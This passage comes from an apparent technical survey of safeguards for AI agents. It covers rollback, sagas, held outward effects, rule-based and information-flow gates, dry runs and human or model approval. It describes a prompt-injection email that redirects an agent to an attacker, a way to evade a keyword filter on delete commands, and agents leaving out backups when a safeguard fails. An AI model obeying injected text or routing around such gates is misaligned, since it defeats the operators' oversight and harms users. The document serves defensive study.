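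Planarian addresses this by restoring the environment but not the agent's context. The agent keeps its record of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state. Guo and colleagues tested this in computer games, where an agent that died could choose an earlier point to return to. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Taking snapshots without returning to them also raised the scores, perhaps by changing the games' timing, but by less. Games are an unusually favourable setting because failed attempts have no consequences outside the game.

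### Compensating for completed steps

An agent can't take a snapshot of an airline's records, so, like Gray's travel agent, it has to request a cancellation. The standard way to organize such requests is the *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long database transactions that would otherwise keep others waiting too long.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the saga to language-model agents. The designer divides a task into steps T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which either completes or leaves no effect. Every step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If step j fails, the whole run is

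T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

There is no Cⱼ because the failed step left nothing to compensate for. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent opens an account for a customer and then pays money into it, it has to take the money out before closing the account.

In their travel example, the system books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If it can't book the Cologne hotel, it cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. The customer may still owe cancellation fees. If these were $80 for the hotel and $150 for the flight, she would be $230 worse off than when she started. A saga brings the customer to a state she may accept in place of the original one, which is a weaker result than restoring the original.

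The order of the steps affects how much she can lose. Suppose a trip needs a non-refundable $600 flight and two hotels with free cancellation, and each booking has an independent 10% chance of failing. If the system books the flight first, there is a 17% chance that it gets the flight but not both hotels, for an average loss of about $103 per attempt. If it books the flight last, she loses nothing, because it can cancel both hotels when the flight fails. The step that is hardest to undo should therefore come last, as the commit point for the whole trip. This rule can't fully protect a trip with two non-refundable bookings, since one has to come first.

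Compensation also has deadlines. If a hotel allows free cancellation until 6 p.m., W is the time left before 6 p.m. Until a completed step is undone, other people can see it and react to it. A hotel that is holding its last room for a trip that never happens may turn away another guest, and the later cancellation doesn't bring that guest back. The compensating step can also fail, for example because the booking service is down, so the system has to keep track of which compensating steps it still has to complete.

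Recovery is harder when the agent can't tell whether a step failed. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 fault scenarios in eight business domains, gives the example of a payment service that charges the customer but whose reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent treats the payment as failed, the saga will compensate for the earlier steps but leave the charge in place. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

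Programmers usually prevent the double charge with an *idempotency key*, a unique number sent with the request so that the service can recognize a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that this is less reliable for agents. The language model rewrites the request each time and may word it differently, so a key calculated from the text may not match. It is probably better for the software around the agent to create one key for the intended payment and reuse it for every attempt.

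SagaLLM also keeps a log of completed steps outside the language model, because an agent that loses track of what it has already done can't choose the right compensations. Chang and Geng gave four language models planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding, then introduced disruptions. In one test, an accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which a driver set off for the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. The tests support the need for a log but give little evidence about compensation, because the paper describes individual cases without success rates and the problems involved no real bookings to cancel.

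Planarian applies compensation to remote databases. A program between the agent and the database adds two queries to each change, one that saves the old values and one that records which rows the change affected. All three run as a single transaction, so no change can go through without the information needed to reverse it. To return to a snapshot, the program applies the reversals from latest to earliest and then restores the local files.

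If the program can't make a call compensable, it rejects the call before execution, so in effect it is a gate that blocks any call without a known undo. The gate doesn't have to judge whether a change is correct, but it would presumably block all outgoing email. Guo and colleagues built the remote part only as a prototype for SQL, the usual language for databases, and they assume that nobody else changes the data that the agent uses. This assumption would often be false in a shared customer database, where writing back an old row can erase a colleague's later correction, as Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests showed for files.

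### Holding back outward effects

Researchers studying how computers recover from crashes encountered the same difficulty, which they call the *output commit* problem. Suppose a program saves a checkpoint at noon, sends a payment at 12:01 and crashes at 12:02. When it restarts from the noon checkpoint, it has no record of the payment and may send it again, even though the bank has kept the money from the first one.

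The usual solution is to hold the payment until the program has saved enough information to guarantee that no later recovery will return it to a state before the payment. The program also has to save this information before it sends anything else out, but it can lose internal work in a crash and repeat it harmlessly.

A program can still crash after saving its record but before releasing the payment, and the record may then show a payment that never went out. If it sends the payment first and saves afterwards, a crash can leave a payment with no record. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that ordering the effect and the checkpoint correctly cannot by itself keep an agent consistent with the outside world. The outside service has to help, for instance by recognizing repeated requests.

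This problem is more common with agents because operators restore them not only after a crash but also to try another approach or remove a mistake. *ACRFence* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat an action whose effects on the outside world were not undone. It proposes logging irreversible calls and checking the log after a restore before allowing similar calls. An operator who adds snapshots to an agent that can make payments therefore also needs such a log, because restoring a snapshot may otherwise cause the agent to pay twice.

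Solving the output commit problem ensures that the agent's records match what it has done, but it doesn't make the payment correct. To prevent a mistake, the hold has to last until someone or something has found adequate reason to think the action is right.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, make irreversible calls wait for the information behind them. In their example, a support agent looks up an order and notes that the customer may have a refund. The system stores this note as tentative, and the refund can't go ahead until the agent has either confirmed or withdrawn it. To confirm it, the system makes four checks:

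1. The agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, unless the source is a highly trusted one.
2. The information still applies at the present time.
3. It doesn't conflict with what other agents have recorded, or it prevails under fixed rules about timing and authority.
4. It doesn't depend on information that someone is withdrawing.

If the note turns out to be wrong, the system traces everything derived from it. It withdraws dependent beliefs, marks summaries for rebuilding, lists reversible actions for compensation and records irreversible ones as "leaked". The operator can at least use the last label to see which refunds to pursue. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system records that compensation is due but doesn't carry it out. It also gives each tool a fixed label, so it can't represent a refund that the company can recall only until the bank settles it.

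MemTX's developers tested it and eight alternatives with five language models on 90 tasks, 60 with a trap and 30 harmless. MemTX did best with four of the models and statistically tied with the best alternative on the fifth and strongest model. It was the only method with which no model took a harmful action. The developers wrote the tasks around six kinds of failure that MemTX addresses, so its advantage in ordinary use may be smaller. Even the strictest version of the gate guarantees only that the memory contains some fully checked information, not that the refund is based on that information.

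Ordinary software has several simpler ways to withhold an effect:

- A draft stays where it is until someone sends it, so the hold has no deadline.
- A timed outbox sends each message after a fixed delay unless someone cancels it.
- A payment queue collects payments and releases them together, perhaps at the end of the day. Card payments often have a similar interval built in, because the bank first reserves the money and the seller collects it later.
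- A staged release gives new software to a few users before everyone else.

A staged release limits how many people are harmed while the operator looks for faults. Suppose a company has 10,000 users and gives a new version to 100 of them first. A bug that crashes the program for one user in 50 has an 87% chance of affecting at least one of those 100. If the bug affects one user in 1,000, the chance is below 10%, and the company will probably release it to everyone. A staged release also can't prevent a secret from leaking, because the first download exposes any password inside the package.

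The agent has to know that an effect is waiting. If the outbox marked a held email as sent, the agent might tell the customer through another channel that the email was on its way, or log the case as closed. If the email is marked "queued" instead, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. Once it needs the reply, it has to stop for the reason Ligatti and colleagues gave, since no reply can come until the email is sent.

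### A margin for each of the support agent's actions

Each of the support agent's five actions can have some margin, but the margins come from different mechanisms and end at different events.

| Action | What provides the margin | When the margin ends | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the shared notes | A snapshot, with a merge if a colleague has edited the file since | When support staff act on the wrong notes | Bad advice already given to customers |
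| Correcting the subscription row | The saved old value | When the billing program charges the wrong price | A wrong charge that needs its own refund |
| Issuing the refund | A payment queue | When the queue releases the money | An overpayment that the company has to ask the customer or bank to return |
| Emailing the customer | A draft or timed outbox | When the email leaves | A disclosure that no second email can remove |
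| Publishing the package | A private test server | At the first public download | Copies that strangers keep |

The operator can extend some of these margins by changing what happens after the action. For example, if the billing program runs only once a night, the company has until that night's run to find a mistake in the subscription row. If the program runs every minute, the saved value is still there, but the customer will probably have paid the wrong price before anyone checks.

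The outward actions also depend on one another. The email tells the customer that her refund is on its way and that she can download a fix, so it would be false if it went out first and the payment then failed. The system should therefore release the refund, then the package, then the email, and stop if any of them fails. This order follows the rule for the non-refundable flight, to leave the irreversible step until last, as far as possible. But the package and the email are both irreversible, so the package needs its own check before release, even though the email is still waiting.

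Holding the three actions together makes some mistakes easier to find. Suppose the agent drafts an email promising a $50 refund but queues a payment of $500. Either could look reasonable alone, but a reviewer who sees both can notice the difference. If the payment had gone out before the agent wrote the email, the reviewer would notice too late to stop it.

This safety makes the customer wait. Her program keeps crashing while the package is held for checking, and the company keeps her money until the queue runs. A company might reasonably release the refund within the hour and hold the package for longer, since a faulty package could affect all its users.

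### Moving the gate to the commit point

Without undo or delay, a cautious operator would have to check every call that changes anything. If an agent made 100 such calls in a task and a person needed a minute for each, the checks would take 100 minutes. When snapshots can undo the 99 calls that make internal changes, and an outbox holds the one email, the agent can make those 99 calls without asking and the person checks only the email before it leaves. She also sees finished work instead of fragments, which is the advantage that Patil and colleagues claimed for checking afterwards, but she sees it before anything irreversible has happened.

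Rollback is an improvement, and operators could use it more widely. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability in how agents handle stored information. Research has focused more on helping agents accumulate and retrieve information than on helping them recover when it is wrong.

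The operator can't move the gate to the end of a task if the agent needs outside responses along the way. An agent that negotiates a price with a supplier over ten emails has ten commit points, because it can't write the second email until it has read the answer to the first. A single review before the last email would come after the first nine had already disclosed information to the supplier. The operator can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent knows or may offer, but each email still needs a check.

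Some outward effects, such as the data in a web request, are also hard to recognize. Withholding effects works only if the sandbox blocks every outward route except those to the outbox. That is practical for an agent that edits documents, but an agent that searches the web for customers' error messages needs outside access from its first step.

Shared internal state causes a similar difficulty. If support staff read the notes while the agent is editing them, they may act on a mistake long before anyone reviews the finished work. The agent can edit a private copy and merge it into the shared notes at the end, which makes the merge the commit point. This delays useful edits as well as harmful ones, and the longer the agent works on its copy, the more likely a colleague is to have changed the same lines.

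Waiting can do harm when circumstances change during the delay. An agent that finds the last seat on a flight may lose it during a 20-minute review. In such cases the hold has to be short enough for the action to still serve its purpose. If no reliable check fits within that time, the operator has to decide in advance whether the agent may act without one.

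## What can be checked before an action runs?

Holding an email in an outbox for an hour makes it safer only if someone or something examines it during that time. To examine an action, a gate needs the proposed call, some facts about the current state, and a specification of what the operator allows. All three are available for some actions, but for others nobody knows how to write the specification.

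### A deletion and an email

Suppose the support agent has to remove 40 test accounts from the customer database and proposes a command that deletes every account whose creator is "test". Before the command runs, a gate can check three things exactly. It can run a read-only query with the same condition to find which rows the command would delete, then compare them with the list of 40. It can look up whether the agent has permission to delete from that table. It can also check whether a snapshot holds a copy of those rows.

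The snapshot check should examine the copy itself, because a record that the agent called a backup tool doesn't prove that the backup worked. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a safeguard for agents that have to change their plans when a tool fails. Before an agent may modify a file, ARGUS verifies that an independent copy exists and matches the original byte for byte.

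The gate also has to account for dependencies between records. Deleting an account may automatically delete its invoices, so a query that counts only accounts would understate the damage. The gate can read these dependencies from the database's definitions.

Suppose the agent proposes an email telling a customer that her refund will arrive in three days. The gate can check exactly whether the address matches the one on her record and whether the amount matches the queued payment. It can't check in the same way whether the text misleads her, because that depends on what she already believes and what she does next. If the bank needs three working days and she writes a cheque on Saturday, counting on the refund to cover it, a nearly accurate sentence can cost her money. There is no agreed formal specification of "misleading" or "harmful" with which a program could compare the text.

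*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows this limit in an experiment with LeanGuard, a gate that checks tool calls against formally written rules. In simulated customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the wording of the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the gate and 30.2% with it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), which proposes strict controls on where an agent's data may go, also does not claim to make free-form text safe.

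### Rules about tools and arguments

The most direct check compares the tool's name and arguments with written rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to her son Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer to her son goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob waits for her answer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider.

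Checking a condition before an action runs is reliable when the condition is a simple fact, but less reliable when it only approximates what the operator cares about. One AgentSpec rule for code matches programs that both fetch a page from outside an approved list of websites and print or write something. The rule examines only the program's text and doesn't trace whether the output came from the fetched page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the data would make AgentSpec more accurate. A rule that searches code for the delete command "rm" has a similar weakness, because a program can join the letters "r" and "m" while it runs.

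LeanGuard's rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, a rule may require that the agent has looked up this order at some point, or that a condition has held continuously since the customer logged in. The gate then allows a call only if

(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no rule fails to evaluate)

The last condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make when a record is missing. Suppose a rule requires that the company has not already refunded an order. If the order's record is missing, a carelessly written program finds no refund and counts the rule as satisfied. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and blocks the action.

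Sankar and colleagues wrote the gate in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that, for every possible history of calls, the gate allows a call exactly when the formal meaning of the rules allows it. The proof happens once, when the operator builds the policy, so each call needs only a quick evaluation. On a benchmark with simulated retail, airline and telecom customers, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. This result confirms that the gate enforced its 45 rules, but not that they were the right rules.

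Many practical gates have no such proof. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that separates the actions a model proposes from those the host program authorizes, and states that this software gives no formal safety guarantee. The design may still be sensible, but its operator has to rely on testing.

### Where data came from and where it may go

A rule that checks a call's arguments can't detect that someone other than the user chose them. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize her emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top email in her mailbox to an attacker. Sending email is part of the agent's job,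 so the call looks normal.

The FIDES system attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When the agent combines several pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of every piece. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A summary that draws on any untrusted source is also untrusted.

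The gate compares these labels with a policy before each call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out two policies that cover most cases:

- **Trusted action:** the call may go ahead if the agent decided on it before any untrusted data entered its context.
- **Permitted flow:** data may leave if every recipient is allowed to read it.

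Ordinary consequential actions must satisfy the first policy, while a tool that sends data out can satisfy either one. The attacker's email fails both because the agent has already read untrusted text and the attacker isn't on the list of readers.

CaMeL, an earlier system of this type, keeps untrusted material away from the model that makes the plan. As Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. This suits a task such as forwarding a named file, but the support agent has to read a complaint before deciding what to do. FIDES also hides untrusted results at first, but it lets the agent open one and then limits the agent's later actions more tightly. The complaint is untrusted text, so once the agent has opened it, a refund would need a person's approval.

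Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approvals by letting a person declare a piece of data trustworthy. If an email contains ten tasks and the user judges it harmless, she can endorse it once instead of approving ten calls. This adds risk, because if she overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, her endorsement also authorizes whatever follows from that instruction.

If the labels and policies are correct, this kind of check guarantees that untrusted text can't cause the actions the policy protects, but not that those actions are right. Costa and colleagues note that a language model can misread a user's wishes even when all its data is trusted. Suppose the support agent, in a trusted context, decides to send one Mrs Garcia's details to the other Mrs Garcia. The permitted-flow policy alone would block the email, but the email passes because it satisfies the trusted-action policy.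 An operator worried about the agent's own mistakes would have to require permitted flow every time.

Information can also leak through the choice of action. Suppose an agent reads a patient's diagnosis and, depending on the diagnosis, sends her employer one of two standard forms. Both forms are public, but which one arrives reveals the diagnosis. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES ignores such leaks. The paper develops a stricter way of tracking them, though its guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

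### Trying the action somewhere else first

A dry run carries out the proposed action on a stand-in for the real system so that the result can be examined. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, used a language model as the stand-in. The model generated plausible responses to an agent's tool calls, so researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building each tool. This is useful for finding risks before deployment, but a simulated response doesn't establish what a real bank or database would do.

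ARGUS uses copies of the real files instead. It addresses a problem that arises when a safeguard is unavailable. If the backup service fails, an agent may find another way to finish its task and leave out the backup. ARGUS lets the agent propose a new plan and tries it out in three steps:

1. It copies the relevant files and the records of which protections are in place.
2. It runs the plan on the copies, one action at a time, and checks before each action that the required protections exist.
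3. If every action passes, it issues an approval that the agent can use once, tied to the state in which the test began.

The dry run catches mistakes in the order of actions. Suppose one plan copies a file and then edits it, while another edits the file and then copies it. Both plans use the same tools and leave a file called "backup", but only the first preserves the original. The dry run stops the second plan at the edit because no copy of the original exists yet.

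Ma and colleagues compared agents with and without ARGUS in 864 runs. They observed 97 cases in which an agent acted without a required safeguard, all among agents without ARGUS. This result is weaker evidence for dry runs than it appears, because ARGUS also checks every real action just before it happens. Those checks probably account for most of the difference, since ARGUS accepted only 23 tested plans in the whole comparison and agents executed 21 of them.

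How much a dry run reveals depends on how closely the test system matches the real one. ARGUS tests database queries on a copy of the database's structure that contains no data. This can reveal that a query touches a forbidden column, but not that a deletion would match 40,000 accounts instead of 40. In many databases, an operator can run a better test by making the deletion on the real data inside a transaction, counting the affected rows, and then canceling the transaction. This isn't completely safe if the database automatically notifies an outside system about each deletion.

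Before an agent sends an email, a test server can show exactly what would arrive in the customer's inbox, including a broken link or a missing attachment. There is no good test for how the customer would react, so the operator would have to ask another person or a language model to guess.

### Analysing code and proving properties

A *static analyser* examines a program's text, without running it, to work out what the program could do. For example, it can trace whether data from a customer's record could reach a command that sends data out. To catch every program that could leak data this way, the analyser has to treat doubtful cases as dangerous, so it also rejects some harmless programs.

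An operator can describe the tools and the rules in logic and have a *solver* search for a counterexample, which is a sequence of calls that the gate would permit but the operator would not want. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, uses the solver Z3 for this. The search only covers sequences up to a chosen length, so if it finds nothing in sequences of ten calls, an eleventh call could still cause a violation. Its model also leaves out some events, such as approvals that arrive at arbitrary times. The search is still worth running because any violation it finds gives the operator a concrete example to fix.

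In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the supplier of a program must send it with a proof that it obeys the recipient's policy, and the recipient checks the proof with a small trusted program. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier's honesty or competence, because a faulty proof fails the check. This is attractive for AI agents because an unverified model could find the proof, which can take great ingenuity, and the recipient would only have to run a routine check.

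Sankar and colleagues apply a related idea to calls that LeanGuard has refused. A program searches for a similar call that the rules allow and returns it with a proof that it is allowed. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can suggest spending 40 instead. The program found an allowed change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument. In 64 of those 88 cases, the change was to send a refund to the customer's original method of payment.

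These proofs show that the policy allows the new call, not that the user wants it. Spending 40 may be pointless if the item costs 70. The policy's designers have to specify which changes preserve the user's intention, and the program can prove only that a change meets their specification. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals after the tests had ended, so agents never received the suggestions.

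### Why no gate can decide every program

Analysis and proof work for many programs, but no method can work for all. According to *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no method can correctly decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether what it does has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever email a password could also be used to tell whether any given program P, with no access to email, finishes. One would write a second program that runs P and then emails the password. The second program sends the email exactly when P finishes, so checking it for the email would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

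The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, always gives an answer, and accepts every program as input, but it allows one that is sometimes too strict. For example, a gate could approve only programs that contain no command for sending data and no way to load further code. Every approval would be correct, but the gate would refuse many harmless programs. LeanGuard similarly blocks general shell commands, which can start any program on the machine, because it can't determine their effects in advance.

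An agent that writes software constantly needs to run new code, so refusing all doubtful code would make it useless. Designers therefore often let the code run in a sandbox and use the gate to check the results before they leave. Suppose the support agent writes a program to calculate overdue refunds. Once the program finishes, the gate can check each refund it lists against the customer's payments, without having to predict everything the program might do in other circumstances. If the program is still running after a minute, the sandbox can stop it.

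Checking a program's output instead of its code works well when the output is simpler than the program, as a list of refunds is. It works less well for the software package that the support agent publishes, because that output is another program, which will run on customers' machines outside the sandbox. The gate can search the package for passwords and test it on a spare computer, but it must again judge code before the code runs. If the output is an email, the gate still has no specification for its text.

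### Asking a model or a person

Some checks depend on meaning, and at present only a language model or a person can do them. A model used as a judge receives the proposed action, any background the designer supplies, and a question such as "Does this email mislead the customer?" It answers in seconds and can take into account things that no rule mentions, but nobody can prove that its answer is right.

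The judge may make the same mistake as the agent, especially if both use the same model. An attacker's text that influenced the agent may also influence the judge. A judge can also be wrong about facts that a simple lookup would settle. Sankar and colleagues had a language model review completed runs for violations of company policy. For some of the violations it reported, the model had disregarded records that the gate had used correctly. In 18 of these cases, the gate had allowed a phone to use foreign networks because the phone was abroad.

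Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, criticizes designs that ask a language model whether a change is acceptable and then follow its recommendation. The criticism is fair for a spending limit, which arithmetic can enforce exactly, but it applies less to the wording of an email, which can't be checked exactly. A language model is probably most useful as a judge there, once simpler checks have confirmed the address and the amount, and when it is given the customer's record.

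A person can supply knowledge that isn't in any database. The user in the AgentSpec example knows which Bob she means, and her answer settles the matter because it is her money. Her approval shows that she authorized the transfer, but not that she understood everything the call would do. If the screen shows only "Delete test accounts?", the person approving can't tell that the command will also delete 300 invoices. The request should therefore show the actual rows or the full text. People also approve carelessly when they get too many requests.

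Approval can fail earlier, when software decides whether the person has agreed. A customer who writes "that sounds fine, but let me ask my husband" has not consented yet. LeanGuard's proof covers the use of a recorded confirmation, but not the step that turns a conversation into that record. In its tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

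### When the world changes after the check

A check may no longer apply by the time the action runs, as with Oma's edited passport application. Computer security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 could go wrong if the information the agent had read changed before it acted. This count doesn't measure how often that happens in practice. They then tried combining pairs of calls into a single tool, so that the agent didn't have to run its language model between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average delay from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

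A shorter delay between the check and the action makes a harmful change less likely but doesn't rule it out. Web pages are especially difficult because they can change at any moment. An agent might decide to click "Cancel", but by the time it clicks, "Confirm" could be in the same place. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers found this problem in ten open-source browser agents.

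Waiting for human approval can extend the delay before a call runs from seconds to hours, and both the call and the world can change in that time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) prevents changes to the call by saving the complete request, including its arguments, and resuming from that saved copy after approval. The agent therefore can't get approval for a $50 refund and then submit one for $500.

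Even if the system saves the approved request, circumstances can change before the action runs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a manager who approves the payment of invoice 4711. The company then blocks the vendor, perhaps because it suspects fraud. The arguments haven't changed, but the reason for approving them no longer holds. The proposed design ties the approval to the relevant state as well as the arguments, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

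The approval should also work only once. LeanGuard and Agenra both mark an approval as used before they send the call. If the payment service fails to reply, the agent can't use the same approval to pay again. But if the payment did fail, the agent needs a new approval to retry it.

For the deletion, the gate can almost eliminate the gap between the check and the action. The approved request should list the 40 accounts by number, because the condition "created by test" might match 45 accounts an hour later. The gate can then check and delete those rows in one transaction, while the database prevents other users from changing them.

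The operator has to choose which state to include by identifying the facts the decision depends on. For a payment, these might be the amount, the bank details and the vendor's status. An approval that depended only on the invoice number would remain valid after the vendor was blocked. But if any change to the database cancelled an approval, a busy company would never complete a payment.

Some of those facts may be in systems that the operator doesn't control. Ma and colleagues say that ARGUS needs the state to stay stable between its last check and the action, and that its guarantees don't automatically cover changes by outside programs or transactions spread over several systems. For example, a company can lock a row in its own database while it sends a refund, but it can't stop the customer from closing her bank account in the same second.

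### When harmless calls add up

A gate can also check every call correctly and still permit a harmful sequence. Sterling describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and either purchase alone is within the budget. If two gates check the purchases at the same time, and each gate's record shows that nothing has been spent, both approve and the agents spend $105,000.

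Sterling's solution is to send every proposal to one component that tracks the whole budget. It approves the first purchase, updates the total, and refuses the second because only $55,000 is left. The total must also include purchases that are approved but not yet complete. LeanGuard therefore reserves the relevant part of a quota before sending a call, and keeps the reservation if it cannot determine whether the call succeeded.

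The gate can apply the earlier jump condition to each call to check that the call keeps the system in K, the set of acceptable states. For the budget, K contains every state in which total spending is at most $100,000. If no call can take the system out of K, then no sequence of calls can, so the gate doesn't need to examine all possible sequences in advance. The 43 tools in the LeanGuard test allow about 147 million sequences of five tool names, even before counting different arguments.

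This argument works only if K describes the harm. Suppose the support agent emails three answers to the same stranger. The first gives a patient's postcode, the second her date of birth and the third her sex. None of these facts identifies her on its own, but together they may. A gate that looks for names in each email will approve all three. To refuse the third, it needs a record of what the stranger has already learned, and perhaps of what the stranger could look up elsewhere.

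The record also has to cover every agent and session involved. If the stranger sends each question to a different agent with its own gate, no single gate has the information needed to refuse. An operator can combine its own records, but it can't include what another company has told the same person.

### What a proof would have to cover

A proof that an action is safe has to connect three things: the action that will actually run, a model of its effects, and a specification of acceptable results. In the notation used earlier, with G(x, a) now standing for the set of all states that might follow from action a in state x, the proof has to show that

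G(x, a) ⊆ K for every state x that fits the gate's evidence

This is the jump condition again, and it must hold in every situation the gate can't rule out. The deletion and the email differ in how much of this condition anyone can write down.

| Part of the proof | Deleting 40 accounts | Emailing a customer |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The exact command, run once | The exact text and address, sent once |
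| The model of its effects | Which rows disappear, including linked ones | Delivery, but not what the reader believes or does |
| The specification | Only the listed accounts disappear, and a snapshot exists | No disclosure to the wrong address, but no agreed definition of misleading or harmful text |

Each part can be wrong even when the proof is correct. If the agent can reach the database by a route that bypasses the gate, it can make changes the proof doesn't cover. If the model leaves out the invoices linked to each account, the deletion will affect more than the proof accounts for. If the operator's list includes a real customer by mistake, the gate will let the agent delete her account.

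Sterling's proofs show that the system keeps to its declared rules whatever the agents propose, but Sterling states explicitly that the system will also enforce a rule that misstates the real policy. LeanGuard's guarantee similarly holds only if the gate receives accurate information, every consequential call passes through it, and the rules are right. For the tests, a language model drafted the rules from written company policies and people corrected them, and no proof could detect an error that those people missed. ARIA's gatekeeper, a proposed AI safeguard that would check proofs about an AI system's actions, would likewise depend on having a correct model and specification.

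An operator can sometimes make an action easier to check by giving the agent less freedom. For example, the company could write a standard refund email and let the agent fill in only the customer's name, the amount and the date. The gate can compare all three with the company's records, so the agent cannot put another customer's medical details in the date field. The wording still has no formal guarantee, but someone can review it carefully once, before the agent uses it. The agent could no longer answer unusual questions in its own words, so staff would have to answer those emails.

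## How often do gates err, and what do they cost?

When nobody can prove that a gate is correct, its operator needs to know its miss rate (the share of harmful actions it approves) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it refuses). Either rate is easy to bring to zero on its own, by refusing every action to avoid misses or approving every action to avoid false alarms.

The rarer harmful actions are, the more harmless actions a gate stops for each harmful one it catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 5 are harmful. A gate that catches 90% of harmful actions and stops 1% of harmless ones will, on average, catch 4.5 harmful actions and stop about 100 harmless ones. A reviewer will find that about one in 23 stopped actions is harmful. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would prevent about 90 of the needless stops, while catching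 every harmful action would add only 0.5 catches on average.

### People and approval prompts

The simplest gate is a request for a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, public by March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

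A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 5 requests in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.95% of them. An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

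An automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a tired person to the automatic check would have helped very little. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the reviewer's.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding a company's database might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it did not report how often either reviewer stopped harmless commands in this experiment.

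*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Stricter gating can therefore make a system less safe, because a reviewer who may answer five requests carefully may, when given three hundred, reflexively approve the one that matters.

People also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving damage to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision.

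Better approval prompts might help. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may exist because users can reject a plan that is safe but poor. But a plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single line of code may not.

With experience, people may move from approving actions to watching them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting works well for a long series of file edits, but an interruption comes too late for an email that is sent immediately.

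### Replacing the person with a model

Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in the experiment, uses a language model to judge actions that simpler rules don't already allow. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a call approved. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the call before deciding.

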